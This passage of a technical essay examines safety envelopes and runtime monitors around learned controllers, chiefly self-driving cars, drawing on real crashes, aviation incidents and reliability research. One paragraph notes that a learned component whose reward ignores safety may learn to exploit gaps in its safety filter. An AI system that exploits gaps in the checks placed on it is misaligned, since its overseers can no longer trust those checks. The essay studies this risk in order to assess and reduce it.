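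The corrected guarantee concerns blame, so it can hold even when the car kills a pedestrian who ran out illegally. Manheim defends this by arguing that nobody expects a careful human driver to avoid every such collision either. That is a reasonable standard for licensing a driver, but it is weaker than preventing harm.

The equations also assume that the brakes respond at once. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Just Auto reported, citing preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board, that the car was travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h) when its radar and laser sensors first detected her, about six seconds before impact. At that speed, the car was about 115 m away from her and needed less than 30 m to stop on a dry road.

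According to the NTSB's final report (2019), Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It determined that emergency braking was necessary only 1.3 seconds before impact, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). The car still did not brake. Uber's engineers had added "action suppression", which delayed braking for one second in case the alarm was false, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking under computer control, to reduce the risk of erratic behaviour. The safety driver began to brake after the impact.

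If the car was still travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h) when it detected the emergency, it was 25 m from the pedestrian. Brakes that delivered 8 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay would have slowed it to about 28 km/h by the time it reached her. The component misjudged a person in the road, and the envelope, which existed to cover such errors, was also at fault because it contained a delay almost as long as the time available.

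Engineers can put a known delay into the braking inequality. At 69 km/h, a one-second delay adds 19 m to the distance the car needs. They can also remove the delay, but then they must accept the false alarms it was meant to prevent or find a better way to avoid them.

### Fallbacks that do harm

The braking proof treats a stationary car as safe, but the right fallback depends on where the car is and what has just happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its usual response to a minor collision was to pull over, so it then did so with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

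The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which moving out of traffic makes sense. The main fault was therefore in the fallback, which the software selected because of a perception error. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that a car would stay stopped after this kind of collision.

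Stopping can also cause harm. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that these requests had piled up. Many cars stopping at once for the same reason can do more harm than one, for example by blocking an ambulance. A proof about a single car and the obstacle ahead of it does not cover this harm.

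Giving the monitor several fallbacks would let it match its response to the situation only if it classifies the situation correctly. A mistake can select a harmful response, as it did at Cruise. Engineers can limit this danger by choosing the response that does least harm if the classification is wrong. After contact with something unidentified, that would usually mean staying put until a person has checked.

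### Monitoring the wrong property

A monitor can work perfectly and still respond to the wrong thing. Fidelity is how closely the property it checks matches the danger that property stands for. On 12 May 1997, the crew of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 bound for Miami, let their speed fall until the aircraft stalled at 16,000 feet. It rolled steeply to both sides and dropped more than 3,000 feet. During the upset, the main flight displays went blank for two or three seconds, "when the situation was at its gravest", according to the first officer.

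The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains that the displays blanked because their computers reset themselves whenever a measurement changed implausibly fast, such as a roll angle changing by more than 40 degrees per second. The designers took such a rate as a sign of unreliable data, which it would be in normal flight, but this aircraft really was rolling that fast.

The NTSB (1997) attributed the stall to the crew's failure to maintain airspeed, not to the monitor. The monitor did what its specification required, but it checked the wrong property, and its false alarm removed the instruments when the pilots most needed them. The NTSB asked for new software that would not reset during an upset. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a better monitor was possible with the data available. They suggest redesigning the system instead, for example by attaching checksums to the data. A checksum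 reveals corruption however violently the aircraft is moving.

Low fidelity can also lead designers to mute an alarm. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one of its four engines over the Netherlands, and a second engine began to fail a few minutes later. The aircraft had enough fuel to reach London, but it was in the wrong tanks. According to the *Report on the Incident to Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (2007) by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, automatic fuel transfer had stopped almost eight hours earlier, when the controlling computer's outputs failed. A second computer was available but could not take control because the system rated it as less healthy than the first.

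A simpler device measured the fuel in the tanks that fed the engines and would have triggered a warning. But the flight warning computer ignored it as long as at least one fuel computer was working, and one was still sending data. The crew had no warning until the engine lost power. They landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

The component (the fuel computers) failed, and the envelope (the backup alarm) was also at fault because it depended on the health of the computers it was there to check. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably chose this arrangement to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had more sensors and could judge fuel levels better. The AAIB recommended that the simple backup device should always be able to trigger the warning. It also asked regulators to require an independent low-fuel warning on large airliners, as European rules already did for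 helicopters and smaller aeroplanes.

Littlewood and Rushby would also change the property being monitored. A monitor could check how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, since the distribution goes wrong hours before any tank runs dry and the check seems unlikely to produce false alarms. They conclude from the two flights that engineers should take the properties to monitor from the assurance case, the argument for why the whole system is safe, rather than from the component's specification. Their reason is that critical software usually meets its specification even when the system around it is in danger. They also see little point in proving a monitor perfect if its property is an imperfect indicator of danger. How well a property indicates danger varies from one situation to the next, so engineers have to estimate it as a reliability.

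Zongo and Wei provide an example with a learned component, a policy controlling drones. Besides the filter that corrected the policy's inputs, they tested one that overrode its actions. This filter used a hand-designed barrier function that combined the distance between two drones with their closing speed. If an action would make the function fall too quickly over the next second, the filter replaced it with the nearest action that would not. Near-collisions were about as frequent as before. At its most cautious setting, when the satellite signal was nearly accurate, the filter overrode almost every decision without making the drones safer.

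Zongo and Wei explain that the policy resolves conflicts through sequences of speed changes over many seconds, and that a one-second test interrupts them. Yet of the two approaches, only overriding the actions can come with an invariance certificate. Correcting the inputs cut near-collisions by 90%, but it works only if the policy responds well to what it receives, so it offers little protection against failures of the policy itself. The comparison is limited because the barrier function was simple, the policy had only three actions to choose from, and the two were not trained to work together. Still, it shows the risk of judging an envelope by whether it has a proof without checking what the proof covers.

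### The dispute over an open world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes making all such assumptions explicit. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee is quantitative and may be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple led a research programme on this idea, Safeguarded AI, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

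In 2024, a supporter commenting on Manheim's post was still waiting for language models to become proficient at proving theorems and writing verified software. Language models now do both on a large scale, but no proof checker can check whether a model of a street matches the real street.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, also argues this in another comment on the post. A controller can act cautiously only if its perception system correctly reports how uncertain it is. He considers this a solved problem for the kinds of variation already in the training data. For new kinds of object, the system must represent them differently from familiar ones, and he believes nobody can guarantee that a learned representation will do so. Predicting how things will move raises the same difficulty, since toddlers, kangaroos and riders of newly invented vehicles all move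 differently. He concludes that "safety in an open world cannot be proved".

The argument is strong wherever a proof depends on recognition. If the car must behave differently towards a pedestrian and a plastic bag, the proof needs a limit on how often the network confuses them, including for pedestrians unlike any in its data. GUARDIAN's calibrated error has this weakness. But some properties can be proved without recognition. A laser measures the distance to a kangaroo as well as it does to a child, and a car that brakes for both does not need to distinguish them. The proof then requires only that a few quantities, such as distance, speed and grip, stay within known limits. Those limits can fail too, as when the beam passes above a low trailer, but engineers can study a few physical quantities much more thoroughly than everything that might appear on a street.

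Ferreira and colleagues pointed out that a car that stops for everything is close to unusable in traffic. Another commenter on Manheim's post expects any provable gate around a driving network either to restrict the network so much that the car drives badly or to permit actions that nobody can prove safe. Manheim replies that most of the rules only restrict speed and following distance, which simple code can check. He concedes that the right-of-way rules work only if the car correctly detects that they apply. A slow robot in a fenced-off factory area can therefore avoid much of Dietterich's objection, but a car in a town cannot, because it has to recognise things.

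A little probability shows what a proof can still contribute. Let *H* be the event that the car does harm in an hour of driving, and *A* the event that all the proof's assumptions hold for that hour. Then

P(*H*) ≤ P(*H* and *A*) + P(not *A*).

The proof rules out the kinds of harm it covers as long as its assumptions hold. Dietterich's objection concerns the chance that they fail. Suppose there are ten assumptions, and each fails in one hour out of 10,000. We can then conclude only that such harm occurs in at most about one hour in 1,000. The real rate may be far lower, because a broken assumption often does no damage, but the proof does not establish that.

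The same division applies to a quantitative guarantee, because a probability calculated inside a world model leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues could use a broader model or a set of models, and Manheim supports mathematical work on reasoning about possibilities outside a given model. Both approaches would reduce that chance, but what remains has to be estimated from evidence about the world.

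A proof can still be useful despite these gaps, because regulators do not demand certainty either. The ATSB concluded that the flaw behind the Qantas accident was within the probability that certification rules accepted for a hazardous failure. The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Manheim agrees that nobody can prove safety in an open world in general, and claims only that proofs can settle narrower questions. Dietterich supports removing every vulnerability that can be removed. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions, and Manheim retitled his post accordingly.

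Assumptions can also return after they have been removed. Dietterich recommends the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as something an organisation must actively maintain, and he warns that budget cuts and staff turnover often threaten it more than novelty does. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the NTSB found an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber's self-driving division had contributed to the Tempe crash. A model of the car's physics would not include the decision to run it with the emergency brake turned off.

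## Can the envelope be assessed separately from the learned component?

Whatever a proof leaves open, engineers have to estimate from evidence, and there is a tempting shortcut. If the learned component creates *r* hazards per hour and the envelope has coverage *c*, then

accident rate = *r*(1 − *c*).

An engineer could run the component to measure how often it creates hazards (*r*), test the envelope to measure the fraction of those hazards it misses (*c*), and multiply the two. Suppose the target is one accident in a million hours. Demonstrating that directly would take millions of hours of driving. But if the component creates one hazard in 1,000 hours and the envelope misses one hazard in 1,000, multiplying the two figures gives the target rate, and ordinary testing can measure both.

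Developers often retrain networks, sometimes on data from cars already on the road, so assessing the envelope separately would save more work with every update. If *c* depended only on the envelope, they could measure it once and re-estimate only *r* after each retraining. Developers also have a reason to rest as much of the safety argument as possible on the monitor. Practitioners told Heyn and colleagues that most safety standards do not suit machine learning, so companies often rely on conventional monitors instead. One objected that safety had moved from the model to the monitor.

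Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe the shortcut and call it "illusory". They draw on theoretical work by Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, which found that coverage depends on the component inside the envelope. The old figure for *c* may therefore no longer apply when the component changes.

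### Coverage is an average

The 20 m rule is far more likely to succeed against late braking than against sudden swerves. Its coverage is therefore an average of its chances of success against each kind of hazard, weighted by how often the network creates that hazard.

Suppose there are only two kinds of hazard, and the envelope stops 95% of type A (late braking) and 20% of type B (swerves). Over some fixed distance, version 1 of the network creates 90 hazards of type A and 10 of type B. The envelope misses 4.5 of type A and 8 of type B, so there are 12.5 accidents, and coverage is 87.5%. The developers then retrain the network, and version 2 creates only 10 hazards of type A, but 20 of type B.

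| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A hazards | 90 | 10 |
| Type B hazards | 10 | 20 |
| All hazards | 100 | 30 |
| Accidents with the envelope | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Coverage | 87.5% | 45% |
| Accidents predicted using version 1's coverage | 12.5 | 3.75 |

Version 2 would be less than a third as dangerous as version 1 if the car had no envelope. But with the envelope in place, the car has more accidents using version 2 than it did using version 1, and more than four times as many as the shortcut predicts.

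The shortcut is too optimistic whenever training mainly removes the hazards that the envelope handles well, even if type B does not become more common. If retraining had left type B at 10 hazards, there would be 8.5 accidents, fewer than before, but the shortcut would predict 2.5. The car as a whole gets worse only if some hazard that the envelope handles badly becomes more frequent.

In this example, engineers could repair the formula by measuring coverage separately for each kind of hazard and adding up the results, because the 95% and the 20% stay the same after retraining. But this method requires a complete list of kinds, each narrow enough that the envelope works equally well throughout it. "Swerves at something close" is too broad, because at 50 km/h on a dry road, prompt braking saves the car from a lorry 15 m away but not from one 8 m away. Nobody has such a list for a component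 whose failures are poorly understood.

### A simulated car at five stages of training

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, drove the car. The envelope contained no machine learning. It used a laser scanner that the network did not use, tracked objects between scans, and braked when the distance and closing speed indicated a crash. The envelope resembled the 20 m rule but also accounted for speed.

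The team saved the network at five stages of training (C1 to C5) and had each version drive the same 2,400 scenarios. The scenarios covered every combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds, and each starting point had a random route through 15 other places. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

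Each version first drove without the envelope until it crashed or reached its destination. The team recorded its commands and replayed the same trip with the envelope to see whether the envelope would have prevented the crash. A false alarm early in the replay would have slowed the car, which might then never have met the hazard. The team therefore let the envelope brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash and counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. Coverage was the share of crashes that the envelope prevented.

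Training made the network safer, though not steadily. Without the envelope, C1 crashed 0.95 times per kilometre in the lightest traffic and C5 crashed 0.29 times. C5 was also much safer than C1 with the envelope, but C2, an earlier version, worked better with the envelope than C5 did.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without envelope, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with envelope, C2 → C5 |
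|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, C5 crashed less often than C2 when both ran without the envelope, but more often when both ran with it. The reversal was largest with twice the vehicles, where C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 without the envelope but 18% more with it.

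With twice the vehicles, C2 caused 0.52 crashes per kilometre that the envelope would stop and 0.17 that it would miss. C5 caused 0.31 and 0.20 respectively, so all of its improvement over C2 was in crashes that the envelope already prevented.

Terrosi and colleagues also calculated the shortcut's error. Combining C5's crash rate with C2's coverage gives an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the shortcut underestimates the crash rate by 39%.

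The drop in coverage is firmer evidence than the rise in crashes. Each version made 600 trips at each level of traffic and could crash at most once per trip, so the 18% rise is based on at most about 150 missed crashes for C2 and 240 for C5. Chance could explain part of a difference that size, although the change was in the same direction at all four levels, which is some reassurance.

The car was also very unsafe, with C5 crashing about once every 6 km even with the envelope. The team stopped training early to have plenty of crashes to count, and all five versions came from one training run. They present the experiment as proof that the effect exists, which means that a safety argument cannot simply assume it is absent. They say the experiment cannot show whether such surprises are common or rare, and they do not offer their numbers as estimates for any real vehicle.

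Coverage also varies when the same envelope surrounds components trained by different methods. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated four-legged robots to race each other to a touchdown line on a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The team added the same learned safety filter to four policies that had been trained without one. By their figures, the filter removed about 22% of the unsafe episodes for one policy, 55% for two others and 72% for the fourth. In a second game, with an attacker and a defender, one policy gained nothing from the filter.

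The games with and without the filter were separate, and the robots played differently in each, so these percentages are not strictly coverage. They still show that the filter's supplier could not have quoted one figure for all buyers. The safety gain defined in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* avoids the mistake of giving a monitor one figure for every component, because it compares a particular component with and without its monitor.

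### Components trained inside an envelope

In Terrosi's experiment, the envelope was added after training. Many developers switch it on during training, so that a component learning by trial and error does not wreck the machine. The envelope then influences what the component learns, so *r* depends on the envelope just as *c* depends on the component.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues studied whether agents come to rely on an envelope used during training. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using several kinds of envelope and ten random seeds for each set-up, and tested the agents with the envelope on and off. They called an agent dependent if it did much worse with the envelope off.

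Agents sometimes depended on the envelope. In a two-dimensional docking task, one group of agents succeeded in 92% of attempts with the envelope and 34% without it. In the pendulum task, removing the envelope made no difference. Within a single set-up, only some seeds produced dependent agents, so dependence was partly due to chance.

Agents can come to depend on the envelope because it corrects dangerous commands before they experience the consequences. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents were less likely to become dependent if they lost a little reward whenever the envelope intervened, but this did not reliably prevent dependence. In two-dimensional docking, the success rate of penalised agents still fell from 73% to 46% without the envelope, whereas in three-dimensional docking it was about 90% with or without the envelope.

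The strength of the penalty also affects how well the component performs without the envelope. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a controller to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight, with a filter that corrected unsafe commands. With a weak penalty for corrections, the controller scored 213 out of 250 with the filter and 11 without it. With a penalty 100 times as strong, it averaged 211 with or without the filter. But whatever the penalty, the drone broke its position, speed or angle limits whenever the team removed the filter. A component can therefore do its task well without the envelope and still need it for safety.

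To find *r*, an engineer must measure the version that will go into service, counting both the times the envelope has to intervene and the times it fails to. A figure from a version trained without the envelope could be far too low.

Penalties for interventions may also reduce coverage, because they train the component to avoid the hazards that the monitor detects but not the ones it misses. Suppose that in the two-hazard example such a penalty removed every type A hazard and left the 10 of type B. Accidents would fall from 12.5 to 8, but coverage would fall from 87.5% to 20%. Someone still using the old coverage figure would expect 1.25 accidents instead of 8. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a monitor's alerts would worsen the loss of coverage, and leave the question to future experiments.

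The learned component's dependence on the envelope need not matter if the envelope has no gaps. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could take the machine out of the largest possible safe set and leaves all other actions unchanged. The paper proves that the best policy learned inside such a filter performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy, if the same filter stays on in service. The component can then leave safety entirely to the filter.

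In their experiments with real filters, one filter simulated a safe stop before it accepted each action, and a simulated car trained with it never hit anything or left its area. Another filter, a learned approximation of the perfect one, reduced violations but let some through. If a component's reward doesn't include safety, it isn't penalized for using the gaps in such a filter, and it may learn to use them if they offer a quicker route to the reward.

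*FAITH* (2026) addresses a related problem, which arises because the filter and the component learn at the same time. As the component improves, it stops producing some kinds of dangerous situation, and a filter trained only on recent experience could forget how to handle them. The method therefore keeps old examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations in the filter's training data. This helps with hazards that might return, but the stored data cannot include a hazard that no earlier version of the component produced.

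### Two safeguards that can both fail

The difficulty is older than machine learning. Engineers have long used two differently designed programs in the hope that one will work when the other fails. Experiments in which teams wrote programs separately showed that the programs can't safely be assumed to fail independently, because some demands are hard for every team. If each program fails on one demand in 1,000, both may therefore fail together on more than one in a million.

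Littlewood and Miller (1989) expressed this mathematically. Let *θ*A(*x*) be the chance that a program of type A fails on demand *x*, and *θ*B(*x*) the corresponding chance for type B. If their averages over all demands are *p*A and *p*B, then

P(both fail) = *p*A × *p*B + Cov(*θ*A, *θ*B).

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be difficult for both types. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, each program independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and neither fails on the others. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000, but they fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the product of their failure rates. If different demands are difficult for the two types, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than the product.

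For the car, *θ*A(*x*) is the chance that the network creates a hazard in situation *x*, and *θ*B(*x*) is the chance that the envelope would miss it. An engineer who measures the envelope on a standard set of hazards and multiplies the result by *r* leaves out the covariance. Estimating the covariance requires knowing which situations are difficult for the network, and retraining changes those. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini concluded in *Modelling software design diversity* that there is clear evidence that diverse designs improve reliability, but no agreement about how much.

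### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults. An assessor can therefore estimate the probability that the secondary system can ever fail, rather than how often it fails.

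They apply the same idea to a complex component with a simple monitor. A perfect monitor, in their sense, is one that will never miss a failure of the component, however long it runs. Over any short interval,

P(component fails and monitor misses it)
≤ P(component fails and monitor is imperfect)
= P(component fails) × P(monitor is imperfect).

The first step is valid because only an imperfect monitor can miss anything. It is also very cautious, since it treats an imperfect monitor as if it missed every failure. The second step works because perfection is a fixed property of the monitor's design. Learning that the monitor has a flaw somewhere gives no information about whether the component will fail in the next second. But learning that the monitor would fail in the present situation suggests that the situation is difficult, and that the component may fail too. The covariance in Littlewood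 and Miller's formula comes from this shared difficulty and has no counterpart here.

The equality assumes that the two probabilities are known, whereas assessors have only beliefs about them. Those beliefs could be linked, for example if failures of the component made an assessor doubt that the engineers had understood the requirements for either part. Littlewood and Rushby think that the beliefs can plausibly be independent when the monitor is very simple and checks properties taken directly from the assurance case. They add a separate term for anything the two parts share, such as a sensor, and arrive at

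system failure rate ≤ *M*1 + *F*A × *P*B1.

*F*A is the assessed failure rate of the component, *P*B1 is the assessed probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M*1 is the rate of failures caused by shared parts. If *F*A is 10⁻³ per hour, *P*B1 is 10⁻³ and *M*1 is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 900,000 hours. Littlewood and Rushby regard values of *P*B1 between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ as credible for simple, thoroughly verified software. Machine-checked proofs that take less effort to produce should make the lower values easier to defend, as long as the specification is right.

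The bound uses the component's failure rate but not its kinds of failure. A monitor that catches every hazard has the same coverage for any mix of hazards, so the shortcut is sound and only *F*A needs a new estimate after retraining. In effect, the engineer claims a coverage of exactly 1, as in the proofs for provable envelopes, and allows for the chance that the claim is wrong.

A *P*B1 of 10⁻³ means that the assessor is 99.9% confident that the monitor misses no failures, and allows that otherwise it might miss them all. It does not mean that the monitor misses one failure in 1,000. Every car of the same model carries the same monitor, so any flaw in it would be present across the whole fleet.

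Littlewood and Rushby's monitor only raises an alarm, so another part of the system has to respond. For the car, *P*B1 would have to cover the braking as well as the detection, or the calculation would need another term for brakes that fail to prevent the crash. The bound also cannot be lower than *M*1. If the network and the monitor share a power supply that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, improving the monitor cannot bring the bound below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Heyn's interviewees said that relying on monitors complicates a design, partly because it takes work to keep the monitor free from interference by the model.

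### Why the bound does not help a heuristic monitor

The 20 m rule cannot be treated as possibly perfect, because engineers already know of hazards it misses, such as low trailers. Its probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and the bound becomes *M*1 + *F*A, which gives the envelope no credit. The rule may still stop 99% of the network's hazards, but showing this requires measurements with that network.

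A monitor with no known failures may still fail in the final round of testing. Littlewood and Rushby write that a single such failure destroys the claim of perfection, and that engineers must then replace the monitor entirely. Most heuristic monitors have thresholds that trade missed hazards against false alarms, so their designers expect some misses from the start. A rule may be perfect at detecting obstacles within 20 m, but that leaves doubt about whether this property adequately represents the actual hazard.

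An envelope that mixes proved and heuristic rules can use the bound for the failures its proved rules cover. Suppose engineers have proved the braking rule for stationary obstacles straight ahead on dry roads, and 99% of the network's failures are of this kind. With the figures above, those failures contribute about 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour. The remaining 1% occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is ten times higher, and the proof does not cover them. A heuristic rule may stop some of them, but its coverage depends on the network. The 99% figure also depends on the network, and retraining could lower it to 90%.

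Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, offer a weaker requirement than perfection. They call a safeguard quasi-perfect if its chance of failing on a demand is below some tiny number *ε*, perhaps so small that nobody expects a failure in the lifetime of the whole fleet. If *p*A is the chance that the main system fails on a demand and *p*B the chance that the safeguard is not quasi-perfect, the chance that both fail is at most

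*ε*(1 − *p*B) + *p*A × *p*B.

Requiring quasi-perfection rather than perfection makes evidence easier to use, because assessors no longer need to tell a perfect safeguard from an extremely reliable one. A long run without failures cannot show which of the two a safeguard is, and in some of the team's earlier calculations even an infinite run did not increase confidence in perfection.

This suits a reactor, where the plant produces the emergencies and neither safeguard influences which ones occur. But a learned component helps to produce the emergencies that its own envelope must handle. A monitor could be quasi-perfect for the hazards of one version and poor for those of the next. To remain valid after retraining, the claim that *ε* is tiny would have to hold for every mixture of hazards that a future version might create, which is almost as demanding as requiring perfection.

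### Harm from false alarms

An envelope can also cause accidents, and neither the shortcut nor Terrosi's measurements include them. Littlewood and Rushby give a matching bound for false alarms:

false alarm rate ≤ *M*2 + *F*B2 × *P*B2.

*P*B2 is the probability that the monitor can raise a false alarm at all, *F*B2 is the rate at which it does so if it can, and *M*2 covers false alarms caused by shared parts. The total used to compare envelopes is the missed-failure bound times the cost of a missed failure, plus the false-alarm bound times the cost of a false alarm.

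The second bound does not include the component's failure rate. A monitor can miss a failure only when the component fails, which is rare, but it can raise a false alarm at any moment of normal operation. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that if false alarms are dangerous, engineers need a much stronger claim of perfection, with *P*B2 perhaps as low as 10⁻⁶. Extensive testing without a false alarm could support a low *F*B2, which would relax that requirement to about 10⁻³. A modest claim is enough where an alarm only prompts pilots to check their fuel.

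A heuristic envelope can raise false alarms, so improving the component may turn the envelope from a benefit into a harm. Suppose the network creates one hazard in 1,000 hours and the 20 m rule stops 99% of them, preventing about one collision in 1,000 hours. Suppose the rule also brakes needlessly once an hour, and one in 1,000 of those stops leads to a collision from behind. The rule then causes about as many collisions as it prevents. If the developers make the network ten times safer and leave the rule unchanged, the rule will prevent about one collision in 10,000 hours but still cause one in 1,000.

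False alarms can also become more frequent as the network changes. In Terrosi's two heaviest levels of traffic, the share of safe moments in which the monitor raised an alert doubled between C1 and C5, from 0.4% to 0.8%. The simulator ran at ten steps per second, so 0.8% is one false alert every 12 or 13 seconds on average, although alerts probably came in bursts. If the envelope had acted on them, the car would have been barely usable, and some of the stops might have caused crashes. Terrosi and colleagues also describe how a more skilful network could make this worse by learning bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that trigger risky emergency braking.

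### After retraining

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to quantitatively reassess the network and the envelope together whenever the network changes. They acknowledge that this is much more work than testing the two separately. One way to do it is their own simulation procedure, in which developers let the new version drive without the envelope, record its crashes, and replay them with the envelope on. Replaying the old version's crashes would be less work, but it would only show how well the envelope handles hazards that the network may no longer create.

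Changes to the envelope need the same treatment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2026 method that updates its shield as it gathers data about the surroundings. The first update usually changes the shield substantially, so the agent is in effect working in a new environment, and its performance drops until it adapts. If the agent keeps learning in service, changing only the envelope can therefore lead to different behaviour and hazards.

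When the learned component is updated, proofs that cover every command still hold, as does a well-founded claim that the monitor is perfect, but coverage measured on the old version does not carry over to the new one.

The old version's accident record is a harder case. Developers who release an improved version would like credit for the old one's years of safe operation. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, developed a cautious statistical method for using an old system's failure history to assess a replacement that is thought to be better. For a car with an envelope, the method has to be applied to the network and envelope together. C5 drove better than C2 at every level of traffic without the envelope, but an assessor who gave it credit for C2's record on that basis would have been wrong about the car with the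 envelope.

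## How can testing find what an envelope misses?

Engineers can predict some of the hazards an envelope misses before they test it together with the network. For example, anyone who knows how the 20 m rule works can guess that a low trailer or a sudden swerve will defeat it. Finding the missed hazards that nobody has guessed is harder.

One simulated crash shows that the envelope has a gap, but not how often the gap would cause crashes on real streets. To estimate that, engineers also need to know how likely each situation is on those streets. To put an upper bound on the crash rate, they need a reason to believe their tests have not missed a common way of crashing. A method that finds crashes quickly may therefore be useless for estimating or bounding their rate.

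The main methods differ in how they choose what to simulate.

| Method | What it assumes about the unknown failures | What engineers learn if no crash occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate ordinary trips | They turn up in ordinary conditions | The crash rate is probably below a limit set by the number of trips |
| Inject faults | They resemble the faults on a list | The envelope copes with those faults in the situations tested |
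| Replace the network with worst-case outputs | They lie within the range of outputs tried | The envelope may be safe with any network, if the search was thorough |
| Search for crashes | Near misses lead the search towards them | This search found nothing within its budget |
| Map the boundary between safe and hazardous conditions | Similar situations have similar outcomes | Any hazardous region is probably small or far from the tests |
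| Oversample rare conditions and correct for it | The altered sample still reaches them | Very little, because the method needs crashes to work with |

### Simulating ordinary trips

The most direct method is to describe the expected streets, weather and traffic as a probability distribution, draw *N* trips from it, and count how many end in a crash. If a trip ends in a crash with probability *μ*, the share of crashes in the sample estimates *μ* with a standard error of

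√(*μ*(1 − *μ*)/*N*).

When *μ* is small, this error is about 1/√(*μN*) as a fraction of *μ*, so a standard error of 10% requires *μN* = 100. If one trip in a million ends in a crash, that means simulating 10⁸ trips.

For *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) ran driving simulations that took about five minutes each. At that speed, 10⁸ trips would take one computer about 950 years. A thousand computers would need almost a year, and the developers would probably have retrained the network by then.

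If no trip ends in a crash, engineers can still bound the crash rate by the same reasoning that applies to driving without accidents. The bound holds only for the distribution of trips they sampled from. If that distribution includes no low trailers, engineers will not discover, even after 10⁸ trips, that the laser beam passes above them.

Testing the network alone on recorded images takes much less effort than testing the whole system, but it is a poor substitute. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's accuracy and the variety of its test inputs provide limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. When a network steers a car, a small error changes what the camera sees next, and the errors can build up or cancel out. Tests on recorded images miss this because the next image stays the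 same whatever the network does.

### Injecting faults

Engineers can also create hazards deliberately through fault injection, in which they corrupt a part's inputs, outputs or timing and observe whether the envelope handles the fault. Jäger and colleagues did this when they inverted their delivery robot's steering for three seconds. For the car, engineers could add 7 m to the laser's readings or delay the brakes by a second, which would test the envelope's weak points as well as the network's.

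*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes tests of a system that taxis an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple controller steers. He and Schumann ran the system in a flight simulator and injected camera faults: images that were too dark or too bright, a fogged lens, and specks of dirt that blocked part of the view.

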